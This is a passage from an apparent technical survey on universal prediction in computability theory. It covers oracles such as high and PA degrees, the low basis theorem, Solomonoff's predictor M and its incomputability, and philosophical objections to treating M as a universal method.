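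The halting oracle 0′ is nevertheless enough to run a mixture with the same guarantees. It helps to use only predictors whose forecast at step t is a binary fraction with t + 4 digits and is never 0 or 1. Any computable measure can be turned into such a predictor by averaging it with the uniform measure, moving each resulting forecast slightly towards 1/2, and rounding. The averaging adds at most 1 bit of loss over the whole sequence, and the later adjustments together add less than half a bit if they shrink quickly enough.

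The halting oracle 0′ can be used to turn any program e into a genuine predictor. Before each forecast, the patched program asks the oracle whether e produces a proper forecast for every string up to the current length. If it does, the patched program uses e's forecast. If it doesn't, the patched program forecasts 1/2 from then on. Programs that always finish are left unchanged. A mixture of the patched predictors dominates every computable measure, and 0′ can run it because each forecast involves only finitely many halting questions and never requires deciding whether a program finishes on all strings.

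### High oracles

In *An analogy between cardinal characteristics and highness properties of oracles*, Brendle, Brooke-Taylor and colleagues (2014) call an oracle A high if its jump A′ can compute 0″. Donald Martin proved that the high oracles are exactly those that can compute a function that eventually stays above each computable function.

The halting oracle, 0′, is high. With it, one can find out which of the first n programs halt on input n, run those, and add 1 to their largest output. For any given computable function, the first n programs include one that computes it once n is large enough, so from then on the result stays above that function. Some high oracles are strictly weaker than 0′.

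Any function g that outgrows the computable functions can take over the halting oracle's part in the patching. Jockusch (1972), in *Degrees in Which the Recursive Sets Are Uniformly Recursive*, gives the argument for functions, and it carries over to predictors:

1. For each program e and each whole number i, allow e a limit of i + g(n) steps on every string of length n.
2. As long as e finishes within the limit on all strings up to the current length, use its forecasts.
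3. Once it misses the limit, forecast 1/2 forever.

Suppose e finishes on every string. The longest time it takes on any string of length n is a computable function of n, so g(n) exceeds it except at finitely many lengths. A large enough i covers those exceptions, and the predictor for that e and i always finishes within the time limit. The list of all these predictors therefore contains every computable one, and a high oracle can run the mixture.

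For functions with whole-number values, Jockusch also proves the converse. Given a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … that contains every computable function, let g(n) be 1 more than the largest of f₀(n), …, fₙ(n). Then g eventually exceeds every function on the list, so any oracle that produces the list is high.

Listing the values of all computable functions is easier than listing programs for them. Jockusch shows that 0′ cannot list programs that all finish on every input and together compute every computable function. If it could, then by the Limit Lemma an ordinary program could guess each entry of the list, with guesses that eventually settle on the true entry. To differ from entry e, we would reserve infinitely many inputs for it. On each of these, we would run successive guesses side by side until one printed an answer, then choose a different answer. We would start from later guesses on later inputs,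 so eventually every guess we ran would be the true entry, and our answer would differ from its answer. The result would be a computable function that is missing from the list, which is a contradiction.

### Naming the source

A learner might have to name a program for the data as well as forecast them. In Gold's version of the problem, the learner reads the values of a function one by one and proposes a program after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program. No computable learner succeeds on every computable function. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum proved that an oracle makes this possible exactly when it is high.

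With a high oracle, one can guess whether a program finishes on every input, revising the guess only finitely many times before it is right. At each stage the learner names the earliest program that currently seems to finish on every input and has not yet contradicted the data. Only finitely many programs come before the first correct one, and the learner eventually dismisses each of them because it either fails to finish on some input or prints a wrong value.

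*Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (Barmpalias and Stephan, 2018) proves the corresponding theorem for random sources. The learner reads a sequence of bits that is Martin-Löf random for some computable measure, meaning that it passes every effective statistical test for that measure. The learner must settle on a program for a computable measure that makes the sequence random, though not necessarily the measure that produced it. Again, the oracles that can run such a learner are exactly the high ones.

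Their learner gives each measure a penalty equal to its place on the list plus its randomness deficiency, and names the measure with the lowest penalty among those that currently seem genuine. The deficiency is the largest amount found so far by which the measure's log loss on an opening of the data exceeds the length of that opening's compressed description. It stays bounded for a suitable measure but grows without limit for one that misses a pattern in the data. In the other direction, Barmpalias and Stephan use any successful learner to construct a function that outgrows every computable function. The theorem still holds if the learner only has to succeed with some fixed positive probability.

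A much weaker form of success needs no oracle. Barmpalias and Stephan construct a computable learner that outputs one suitable program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often. An observer cannot tell at any stage which program will recur infinitely often.

### Forecasting only at chosen positions

Ongay-Valverde and Tveite (2018), in *Computable analogs of other cardinal characteristics*, study a looser kind of prediction, in which a predictor uses a function's earlier values to guess the next one, but only at an infinite set of positions fixed in advance. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors at those positions. An oracle has prediction degree if it can run a single predictor of this kind that succeeds on every computable function.

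Every high oracle has prediction degree, because it can list the values of all computable functions. The predictor finds the first function on the list that agrees with the values so far and guesses that function's next value, so it makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. Ongay-Valverde and Tveite phrase this argument in terms of a list of programs, which 0′ cannot produce even though it is high, but the proof only needs the list of values.

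The converse fails, since they also construct an oracle of prediction degree that computes nothing high. This depends on the predictor being allowed to skip positions. If it had to guess at every position, we could use its guesses to extend each finite string of values forever. These extensions would include every computable function, because the predictor makes no errors on such a function after some initial segment. Only a high oracle can produce a list that includes them all.

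Ongay-Valverde and Tveite prove that, even with this freedom, an oracle of prediction degree must compute at least one function that no computable function bounds. Suppose it did not, and let f(n, k) be the largest guess the predictor could make at position n after any values below k. Some computable function g would then lie above f. We could compute a function x by setting x(n) = g(n, k) at each position n, with k chosen larger than all the previous values. Every guess the predictor made on x would be too small.

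### For bits, a completion of arithmetic is enough

The function x escapes by taking values that are too large. A bit has only two possible values, and an oracle that is not high can be enough to forecast every computable bit sequence.

Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted. A completion of it marks every sentence as true or false, without contradiction, and marks all the theorems as true. No program can compute a completion on its own, and an oracle has PA degree if a program can compute one with its help. A completion may include false sentences, such as the claim that a certain program stops when it runs forever, provided that the axioms cannot refute that claim.

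*Coding information into all infinite subsets of a dense set* (2023) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to apply. Given any program that, on each input, prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever, an oracle of PA degree can compute a 0 or 1 for every input, matching the program's output wherever there is one. For input n, it answers 1 if the completion contains the sentence "the program prints 1 on input n", and 0 otherwise. If the program prints 1, the axioms prove the sentence, so the completion contains it. If the program prints 0, the axioms refute the sentence, so the completion does not contain it. If the program never stops, either answer will do.

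We can apply this to a single program that takes two numbers e and n, runs program e on input n, and prints 0 if the answer is 0 and 1 if it is anything else. Filling in its blanks gives an infinite table with one row for each e. The rows below are an invented example.

| Program | Bits it prints on inputs 0 to 5 | A possible row in the filled table |
|---|---|---|
| Always finishes | 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
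| Stuck from input 3 onwards | 1 1 0 – – – | 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Stuck on odd inputs | 1 – 1 – 1 – | 1 0 1 1 1 0 |

If program e prints a bit sequence, row e is that sequence, so the table contains every computable bit sequence. It also contains some uncomputable ones, because for some programs there is no computable way to fill in the blanks. The table does not show which bits a program printed and which the oracle supplied.

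The mixture gives row 0 the weight 1/2, row 1 the weight 1/4, and so on. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the rows that begin with x. The oracle can compute this probability to any accuracy, since the rows far down the table have little total weight. The probability is never zero, because every finite string begins some computable sequence. By dominance, the mixture learns every computable bit sequence and loses at most e + 1 bits on the sequence in row e.

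The same table covers random sources. We can write all of a predictor's forecasts, digit by digit, as one long bit sequence. If the forecast at each step t has t + 4 binary digits, we can also read any bit sequence as a predictor. Read this way, the rows of the table include every computable predictor of that form, so a weighted mixture of them dominates every computable measure. An oracle of PA degree can therefore run a mixture with all the guarantees of ξ, up to a few extra bits.

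Jockusch proves that an oracle can list a family containing every computable bit sequence exactly when it is high or has PA degree. This also determines which oracles can run a predictor that learns all these sequences. An oracle that runs such a predictor can extend each finite string by repeatedly adding the bit the predictor favours, using approximate forecasts to avoid having to detect exact ties. On any computable sequence, the favoured bit is always correct from some point on, so extending a long enough initial segment produces the sequence itself. The oracle can therefore list a family containing every computable sequence, so by Jockusch's theorem it must be high or have PA degree.

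A predictor can still beat a fair coin on every computable sequence when its oracle meets neither of Jockusch's conditions. *Covering the recursive sets* (Kjos-Hanssen, Stephan and Terwijn, 2017) constructs an oracle with which a single betting strategy wins unlimited amounts on each of these sequences. In terms of log loss, a predictor run with this oracle gains an unbounded lead over the constant forecast of 1/2. The oracle is not high, because every function it computes has a computable upper bound. It does not have PA degree either, because every oracle of PA degree computes a Martin-Löf random sequence, and this one computes no sequence that is random even by a weaker standard. By Jockusch's theorem, no predictor run with this oracle converges on every computable sequence.

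### The low basis theorem

An oracle is low if its jump, the halting problem for machines that use it, is no harder than the ordinary halting problem, 0′. A low oracle is strictly weaker than 0′ and never high. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that some oracles of PA degree are low. *Π^0_1 Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare, 2010) gives a proof that builds the oracle and settles its halting problem at the same time.

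Write each way of filling in the table as an infinite branch of a binary tree. A program can prune the tree by cutting off a branch when it discovers that some program printed a different bit. Infinitely many branches always remain. Now take the machines that use an oracle, one at a time. For the first machine, use 0′ to ask whether the tree still has arbitrarily long openings on which the machine has not stopped:

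- If it does, keep only those openings. On every infinite branch that remains, the machine runs forever.
- If it doesn't, leave the tree alone. The machine stops on every infinite branch.

The halting oracle can answer this question because a finite tree has an empty level, which a search would find. The construction repeats this step for the second machine, the third, and so on. Each step leaves an infinite tree, and at least one infinite branch lies in all of these trees. This branch fills in the table correctly, so it has PA degree. Since 0′ can follow the whole construction, it can tell for every machine whether it halts with this branch as its oracle.

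The resulting oracle cannot solve the halting problem, yet a machine that uses it can learn to predict every computable bit sequence. The machine cannot settle on a correct program for every such sequence, because Gold's task requires a high oracle even for bit sequences, as Barmpalias and Stephan note. Predicting the next bit is therefore strictly easier than identifying the rule. A variant of the construction in Diamondstone and colleagues' survey gives an oracle of PA degree such that every function it computes has a computable upper bound. By Ongay-Valverde and Tveite's argument, such an oracle can forecast all computable bit sequences but not all computable functions with unlimited values, even if it can choose which positions to forecast.

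These oracles are close to 0′ in another respect. Day and Reimann (2012) show in *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* that if an oracle of PA degree cannot compute a particular set whose members a program can list, then the oracle and that set together can compute 0′.

### An endless ladder below one halting oracle

Let P₀ be a low oracle of PA degree. Every predictor that runs on P₀ has an adversarial sequence that a machine with P₀ can compute. Another predictor that runs on P₀ can learn that sequence, but learning every sequence that P₀ can compute requires a stronger oracle. The jump of P₀ is strong enough, but so is some oracle weaker than the jump.

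Relativising the previous construction to P₀ gives an oracle P₁ that can fill in the blanks of any program that uses P₀. A table computed with P₁ contains every bit sequence that a machine with P₀ can compute, including these adversarial ones, so the mixture of its rows learns them all. The low basis theorem also relativises, so we can choose a P₁ whose jump is no stronger than the jump of P₀. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) calls such a P₁ low over P₀, and proves in one line that an oracle that is low over a low oracle is itself low.

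The jump of P₁ is therefore still 0′, and we can repeat the step to obtain P₂, P₃ and so on. Each oracle is strictly stronger than the one before, but none can solve the halting problem. Each predictor learns the sequence that defeats its predecessor. The jump of every oracle in the series is 0′, which can run a predictor that learns every sequence computable from any of them. A full jump is thus always sufficient to learn every sequence computable from the previous oracle, but it is far more than necessary.

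No single oracle is the weakest that can run a predictor for all computable bit sequences. *Low upper bounds of ideals* (2007) reports a theorem of Stephen Simpson that whenever an oracle A can fill in the blanks for an oracle B, some oracle C lies strictly between them, such that A can fill in the blanks for C and C can fill them in for B. Infinitely many such oracles therefore lie between P₀ and P₁. Others lie between P₀ and having no oracle at all, so no oracle of PA degree is the weakest. Some high oracles are minimal, meaning that everything they compute is either computable without an oracle or as strong as they are, but none of these is the weakest either, because a low oracle of PA degree cannot compute them.

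A single low oracle can even encode an entire endless ladder. Logicians study collections of oracles that are closed under computation and in which, for every member, another member can fill in its blanks. *Uniform almost everywhere domination* identifies these collections with the standard models of the axiom system WKL₀, and *Low-like basis theorems for Ramsey's theorem for pairs in first-order arithmetic* (2026) shows how to encode one of them as a low oracle W. A mixture of the bit sequences listed in W learns every sequence that any oracle in the collection can compute. W can compute the sequence that defeats this mixture, and since W is low, another endless ladder fits between W and 0′.

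## Solomonoff's predictor: universal in its class, though its forecasts are not computable

Running a mixture of all computable measures requires a halting oracle, because no program can tell which programs will get stuck and stop producing output. Solomonoff's predictor includes those programs, so an ordinary program can list everything in the mixture and approximate the probability of any string from below. But no program can compute the forecasts, and philosophers disagree about whether the predictor counts as a method of prediction.

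### A universal machine reading coin tosses

Besides the mixture of computable measures, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed basing the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given its description. Solomonoff offered few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the exact definitions in 1970 and 1971.

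Levin's version uses a monotone machine, which reads input bits and prints output bits one at a time and cannot erase what it has printed. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each input bit. Then M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output begins with the string x. A particular input of length n comes up with probability 2^(−n), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all inputs p that are just long enough to make the machine print x,

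where |p| is the length of p. There is a different M for each universal machine.

M is a semimeasure and not a measure, because some inputs make the machine print a few bits and then run forever in silence. A small invented machine shows the effect:

- If the first toss is 1, the machine copies all later tosses to the output.
- If the first two tosses are 00, it prints 1s forever.
- If the first two tosses are 01, it prints a single 1 and then nothing more.

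The output begins with 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. It begins with 11 with probability 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, and with 10 with probability 1/8. These last two probabilities add up to 1/2, which is 1/4 less than 3/4. The missing 1/4 is the probability of tossing 01, after which the machine never outputs a second bit.

### Why a program can list the class

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running the universal machine on all inputs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) each time an input p finishes printing x. M is therefore lower semicomputable, and so is the semimeasure that any other monotone machine produces from coin tosses. Levin proved the converse, that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. We can number the machines, so a program can list all these semimeasures.

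A single stuck program could prevent us from computing the mixture of computable measures. For M(x), we add a program's share to the sum only if and when it prints x, so we never need to know whether it is stuck.

Sterkenburg compares this to a familiar step in computability theory. No program can list all the functions that are computable on every input, just as none can list all the computable sequences. But a program can list all the partial computable functions, whose programs may run forever on some inputs. The diagonal argument fails there because if program i never stops on input i, there is no value for a new function to differ from. Others have used the same step to get a universal object, including Per Martin-Löf, who defined randomness by a universal test.

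The leak is unavoidable for a universal predictor of this kind, because any lower semicomputable measure is also computable, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A measure's probabilities for all strings of length t add up to exactly 1, so we can improve the approximations until their total passes 0.999, after which none of them can rise by more than 0.001. The same works for any other permitted error. By Putnam's proof, a computable measure cannot learn every computable sequence, so a lower semicomputable semimeasure that learns them all must lose probability somewhere.

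### Universal within its own class

The universal machine imitates machine i after reading a code for it, say of length c bits. The coin produces this code with probability 2^(−c), and the later tosses then serve as machine i's input. If νᵢ is the semimeasure that machine i produces, it follows that

M(x) ≥ 2^(−c) νᵢ(x) for every string x.

M therefore dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and its regret against νᵢ is at most c bits. The class includes all computable measures, so M's forecasts converge whenever the source is computable.

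If a 100-bit input makes the universal machine print a computable sequence, M gives every opening of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), so M's total loss is at most 100 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so M makes at most 100 of them. For random sources, Leike and Hutter cite a bound on expected errors. If a predictor that knows a computable source makes E errors on average, M makes at most about E plus a constant multiple of √E.

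Unlike the mixture of computable measures, M belongs to the class that it dominates, as do the versions of M that come from other universal machines. This seems to escape Putnam's argument. M meets the learning condition in full and a weaker version of the computability condition, since a program can approximate it from below.

Sterkenburg also reports a theorem that characterizes the same family of semimeasures without mentioning program length. They are exactly the mixtures, with computable positive weights, of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A biased coin produces the same family, although an input's contribution then depends on its mix of 0s and 1s as well as its length. The theorem weakens a popular claim that M justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. M gives high probability to strings with short descriptions, but the proof that it learns uses only dominance,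 which any such mixture has regardless of how it is described.

### Forecasts are ratios

M's forecast that 1 follows x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program's approximations of M(x1) and M(x) only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the program has so far found that M(x) is at least 0.10 and M(x1) is at least 0.06, which gives a provisional forecast of 0.6. It then finds an input of weight 0.05 that prints x followed by 0. The denominator rises to 0.15, the numerator stays at 0.06, and the forecast drops to 0.4. If it next finds an input of weight 0.05 that prints x followed by 1, the forecast rises to 0.55.

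This leaves open whether some cleverer program could produce guesses that only rise. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that none can. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, which Leike adopted in place of the original. Suppose, for contradiction, that a program can approximate M's forecasts from below. We can then build a sequence as follows:

1. Consider strings of 1s of every length, and approximate M's forecast for another 1 after each of them, all side by side. Stop when one of the approximations passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because 1111… is a computable sequence and M learns it.
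2. Write down that many 1s, followed by a 0.
3. Search in the same way for a number of further 1s after which the forecast for another 1 passes 1/2. This also must happen, because the string so far followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence.
4. Write down those 1s and another 0, and repeat step 3 forever.

The result is a sequence of runs of 1s separated by single 0s. It is computable because every search ends. M gives each 0 a probability below 1/2, so each 0 adds more than 1 bit to M's loss. There are infinitely many 0s, so the total loss is infinite. But M's loss on any computable sequence is at most the length of an input that prints the sequence, so the supposed program cannot exist.

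The proof needs guesses that never fall, because once such a guess passes 1/2, the true forecast must be above 1/2 as well. If we instead run the procedure with guesses that a program can make, which move up and down, the searches still end and the resulting sequence is still computable, so M learns it. M must therefore give almost all of the 0s a probability close to 1. At each of these 0s, the true forecast for a 1 was close to 0, although the guess that led us to write the 0 was above 1/2.

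Sterkenburg points out that this is essentially Putnam's original argument. Forecasts that are approximable from below meet the weaker computability requirement in Putnam's version, so every predictor with such forecasts, not only M, fails on some computable sequence.

Leike and Hutter's original proof uses a different weakness of M that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had discovered. In some sequences every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. The other bits follow no computable pattern, so M's guarantee for computable sequences does not apply. Suppose M's forecasts were lower semicomputable. Then a lower semicomputable rival could copy M's forecasts for the unpredictable bits and give every repetition probability 1. M would dominate this rival, so M's regret against it would be bounded. But M loses at least a fixed amount on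 infinitely many repeated bits, where the rival loses nothing, so the regret is unbounded.

### What to do with the lost probability

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways to interpret the leak. One can take it literally, as the chance that the sequence ends, or treat it as a defect of the predictor, which does not specify how to divide some of its probability between 0 and 1. On the second view, M stands for a family of measures, each dividing the lost probability differently. In the small machine above, the forecasts after a single 1 are 1/2 for another 1 and 1/6 for a 0, with 1/3 missing, so the measures in the family give another 1 any probability from 1/2 to 5/6.

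Both interpretations have drawbacks. Sterkenburg objects to the first that the setting was supposed to be general because anything can be encoded as an endless binary sequence, so if the data might end, the encoding should represent that too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) raises the standard objection that probabilities that do not add up to 1 can lead to a certain loss. Somebody who took the small machine's forecasts as fair prices would charge 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the next bit is 1, and about 17 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is 0. If another bit is sure to come, the seller of both bets collects about 67 cents and must pay out $1.

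Solomonoff's remedy was to normalise M by dividing the two forecasts at each step by their sum, which turns 1/2 and 1/6 into 3/4 and 1/4. The normalised version is a genuine measure and gives every string at least as much probability as M does, so it still dominates everything M dominates. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), it also learns every computable pattern that governs only some of the bits, including the repeated bits that M can fail to learn.

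Another remedy is to count only the inputs that make the machine print forever. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture. Its total is still below 1, but multiplying it by a constant turns it into a measure. A quantity is upper semicomputable if a program can approximate it from above. Leike and Hutter classify all four versions as follows.

| Version | Probability of a whole string | Forecast for the next bit | Oracle that computes both |
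|---|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable, not computable | limit computable, not lower or upper semicomputable | 0′ |
| M, normalised | limit computable, not lower or upper semicomputable | the same | 0′ |
| Measure mixture | upper semicomputable with 0′, not limit computable | not lower or upper semicomputable even with 0′ | 0″ |
| Measure mixture, normalised | not lower or upper semicomputable even with 0′ | the same | 0″ |

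Leike and Hutter prove the negative results in the last two rows only for certain universal machines. They build a machine that treats 0s and 1s symmetrically, except for one special program for each number n. This program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then continues printing forever only if the answer to the nth instance of some second-level question is yes. If the answer is no, the measure mixture gives the string of n + 1 ones and a zero the same probability as the string with 0s and 1s swapped. If the answer is yes, the two probabilities differ by 2^(−n−2). A program that could approximate the mixture in the limit could therefore settle second-level questions in the limit, which no ordinary program can do.

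Removing the faulty programs therefore makes the predictor harder to compute. Leike considers limit computability the minimum requirement for any ideal of this kind, since an ordinary machine cannot approach an ideal that lacks it. M and its normalised version meet this requirement, but for some universal machines the measure mixture does not.

### Can a method be universal?

In his paper on Putnam's argument, Sterkenburg considers the best case for calling M a universal method. If the lower semicomputable semimeasures were the only possible prediction methods, M would be one of them, and its total loss on every sequence would exceed any other method's by at most a fixed number of bits. This would vindicate M in Reichenbach's sense, whatever the source of the data.

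Sterkenburg rejects this because a prediction method is a rule for making forecasts. We should therefore sort methods by how computable their forecasts are, not by how computable the underlying semimeasures are. No class defined in this way contains a predictor that is universal for the class:

- If the forecasts have to be computable, Putnam's proof applies.
- If they have to be lower semicomputable, the runs of 1s provide a computable sequence that defeats any given predictor.
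- If they have to be limit computable, Putnam's proof applies again once every machine has a halting oracle. It produces a limit-computable sequence that defeats the given predictor.

The same proofs relativise to every further level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands" and that a universal learning machine is impossible. He reached the same conclusion in his dissertation, *Universal prediction* (2018), and defends it again in his 2026 chapter on Solomonoff induction.

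A program can approximate a limit-computable forecast, but Sterkenburg asks what it would be like to use one. The user has to stop refining the forecast before the next bit arrives and act on the current guess, without knowing whether it has settled. If the user follows a computable rule, such as running the approximation for a million steps before the first bit, two million before the second, and so on, then the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. If the user's decisions to stop follow no computable rule, then the user is relying on an uncomputable ability, and no program could produce the resulting forecasts.

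The mathematical part of this argument is secure, but the philosophical part depends on requiring a universal method to match every method of its own kind. A defender can drop that requirement and ask only that M match every computable predictor, which it does. Sterkenburg then asks why the defender would not use the mixture of computable measures instead. That mixture has the same guarantee, its probabilities sum to one, and it assumes only that the data come from a computable source. As the previous section showed, some oracles weaker than 0′ are enough to compute an equivalent mixture.

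M is useful in practice as a benchmark, though not as a source of forecasts. A program can approximate M(x) from below, so it can approximate M's total loss on x from above. For example, if someone finds a 300-bit input that makes the universal machine print a million bits of data, M's total loss on those data is at most 300 bits. Such a bound can show afterwards that M would have predicted the data well, even though nobody could have computed its forecasts beforehand.

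### M as a gold standard

Solomonoff never claimed that anyone could run his predictor exactly. Neth quotes him as writing in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". In a 2009 abstract, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff went further, writing that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". The usual proposal is to limit how many steps each program may run, and to raise the limit as more computing power becomes available. Removing the limit entirely gives M.

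M also depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose the data so far are ten 0s. A machine with a very short input for endless 0s may give a version of M that strongly favours another 0. But we could just as well design a universal machine with a very short input for ten 0s followed by endless 1s, and its version of M may favour a 1. Defenders answer that this matters less and less as data accumulate. Any two versions of M dominate each other, so each gives probability 1 to their forecasts eventually agreeing. (Sterkenburg notes that for each pair there are still some sequences on which they never agree.)

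Neth argues that one cannot answer the problem of computability with approximation and also answer the problem of choosing a machine with convergence. An approximation used for forecasting must be computable and its probabilities must add up, so it is a computable measure, and by Putnam's proof it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. If a second approximation gives that sequence a positive probability, the two need not converge. Neth cites a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that the second approximation must then give a positive probability to the two polarising. They polarise if the difference between their probabilities for some future events approaches the maximum as both are updated on more of the same data.

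Two simple predictors show how this can happen: Laplace's rule, and a mixture that gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the sequence 010101…. On that sequence, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of about 1/2 forever. The mixture gives it more than 0.999 after only ten bits, and its forecasts converge to 1. Before any data arrive, the mixture assigns this outcome a probability of at least 1/2, while Laplace's rule assigns it zero.

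Requiring all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same sequences would defeat the purpose of M, which was to exclude no computable sequence. Each approximation has to exclude at least one, so under this requirement they would all exclude it in advance. Neth also considers the reply that M represents the defender's real beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them, but doubts that a person or any other physical system could have an uncomputable prior, because whatever such a system does seems to reflect a computable one.

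The dilemma shows that approximations are not guaranteed to agree. Two well-designed approximations may still agree on all the data anyone ever observes. But a defender who relies on this is making an extra assumption about the data, when M was supposed to assume only computability.

Sterkenburg objects that the gold standard offers almost no guidance, in machine learning in particular. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation of M, so the claim that machine learning is moving closer to M would be true whatever methods the field had developed. The advice to approximate M leaves open which version to aim for and which approximations will do better in the near future, and every computable approximation loses the universality that made M attractive. His example is a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues,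 who found that randomly initialised neural networks favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly, and who suggested a link with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may help to explain why such networks generalise well, but he thinks the link adds nothing. Because the networks are computable, they favour some patterns at the expense of others, and he thinks researchers would learn more by working out which patterns those are and when they suit the data.

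## The sequence a halting oracle computes against Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor, M, learns every computable sequence, so no ordinary program can print a sequence that defeats it, but a machine with the halting oracle, 0′, can print one. M never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability much above 1/2, and the sequence passes every effective test for randomness. How badly M fails on it depends on how we score predictions.

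### Building the sequence

A machine with 0′ can compute M's limit-computable forecasts to any accuracy. As in the approximate version of Putnam's proof, it may be unable to detect an exact tie, so it allows for a small error:

1. Compute M's forecasts for a 0 and for a 1, each to within 1/8.
2. Output the bit with the lower estimate, or 0 if the estimates are equal.
3. Add that bit to the string so far and repeat.

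Suppose M gives one of the bits a probability above 5/8. The other bit then has a probability below 3/8, because the two add up to less than 1. The estimate for the first is above 1/2 and the estimate for the other is below 1/2, so the machine outputs the other bit. M therefore gives every bit in the sequence a probability of at most 5/8, and its log loss on each one is at least log₂(8/5) ≈ 0.678 bits.

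No program can print this sequence. If a 100-bit input made the universal machine print it, M's total loss would never exceed 100 bits, but the loss exceeds 100 bits by step 148. The same argument rules out inputs of every other length.

### Two bounds that force the forecasts to 1/2

With a constant error of 1/8, M might still do better than a coin. If it gave every true bit a probability of 5/8, it would lose 0.678 bits per step, while a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 loses 1. To prevent this, the machine can compute the forecasts to within 1/8 at the first step, 1/16 at the second, 1/32 at the third and so on. M then gives the first bit a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/8, the second at most 1/2 + 1/16, and so on. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound on M's probability for the first n bits:

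2^(−n) × (1 + 1/4)(1 + 1/8)(1 + 1/16)… < 1.6 × 2^(−n).

By dominance, if a k-bit code makes the universal machine copy the rest of its input to the output, M assigns every string of length n a probability of at least 2^(−k) × 2^(−n). M's total loss after n bits of the adversarial sequence is therefore between n − 0.68 and n + k bits. The coin predictor loses exactly n bits, so M's regret against it is at most k bits, and M never beats it by more than 0.68 bits.

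These bounds also imply that M's probability for the true bit converges to 1/2. At some steps M loses slightly less than the coin predictor's 1 bit, but these gains total less than 0.68 bits over the whole sequence. M's net deficit never exceeds k bits, so at the steps where it loses more than 1 bit, the excess totals at most k + 0.68 bits. Each true bit to which M assigns a probability below 0.49 adds at least 0.029 bits to this excess, so if k is 10, the entire infinite sequence contains at most 366 such bits. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 1/2.

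M's probability for the other bit also converges to 1/2, because it can be lower than the true bit's probability only by an amount that shrinks to zero, and the two cannot add up to more than 1. At late steps, M therefore leaves almost no probability unassigned, and its forecasts approach those of a fair coin.

### A fixed sequence that is Martin-Löf random

The upper bound also implies that the adversarial sequence is Martin-Löf random, although a fixed rule determines every bit. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) states the Levin-Schnorr theorem, by which a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure exactly when M's probability for each prefix is at most a fixed multiple of the measure's probability. Here the measure is fair coin tossing and the multiple is 1.6.

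We can also see this from program lengths. An input of length L that makes the universal machine print the first n bits contributes 2^(−L) to M's probability for them. That probability is below 1.6 × 2^(−n), so L must be at least n. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Levin noted that the proof of the randomness criterion works for minus the logarithm of M as well as for a measure of program length.

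Claus-Peter Schnorr found an equivalent description in terms of gambling, which *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) surveys. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no betting strategy with lower semicomputable capital wins unlimited amounts on it at fair odds. A gambler who starts with $1 and splits their capital at each step between 0 and 1 according to M's forecasts has 2ⁿM(x) dollars after a string x of length n. This gambler always has less than $1.60 on the adversarial sequence.

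A slightly better program could learn the sequence that defeats Laplace's rule, but no program can do well on the sequence that defeats M. M's regret against any computable predictor is bounded, and M loses at least n − 0.68 bits, so every computable predictor loses at least n bits minus some constant. A machine with the oracle 0′ can compute the sequence and lose nothing, and versions of Solomonoff's predictor that use 0′ can learn it.

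M's forecasts need not approach 1/2 on a random sequence. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) uses a slightly different rule. At step n, the rule adds a 0 if M assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n) to the string so far followed by 0, and a 1 otherwise. The halting oracle can apply this rule exactly, because a program that searches for evidence of a higher probability stops if and only if the probability is higher. M's probability for the first n bits is again at most 2^(−n), so the sequence is random. But the rule limits only the probability of the whole string, so individual forecasts can still be high.

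Hutter and Muchnik show that for some versions of M, they are. As a program's approximations of M rise, its provisional version of the sequence moves only forwards in dictionary order. A lower semicomputable semimeasure can therefore spread its probability evenly over all the sequences that come before the true one. Whenever the next true bit is 0, every sequence that continues with a 1 instead comes after the true one, so this semimeasure assigns probability 1 to the 0. A mixture of 8/9 this semimeasure and 1/9 M is also a version of M, and it gives the true bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fraction of steps that does not shrink to zero. Its losses at other steps cancel these gains, up to a constant. Hutter and Muchnik prove that the mixture of all computable measures does better, with forecasts that converge to 1/2 on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

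### Wrong guesses and log loss: an exchange from 2009

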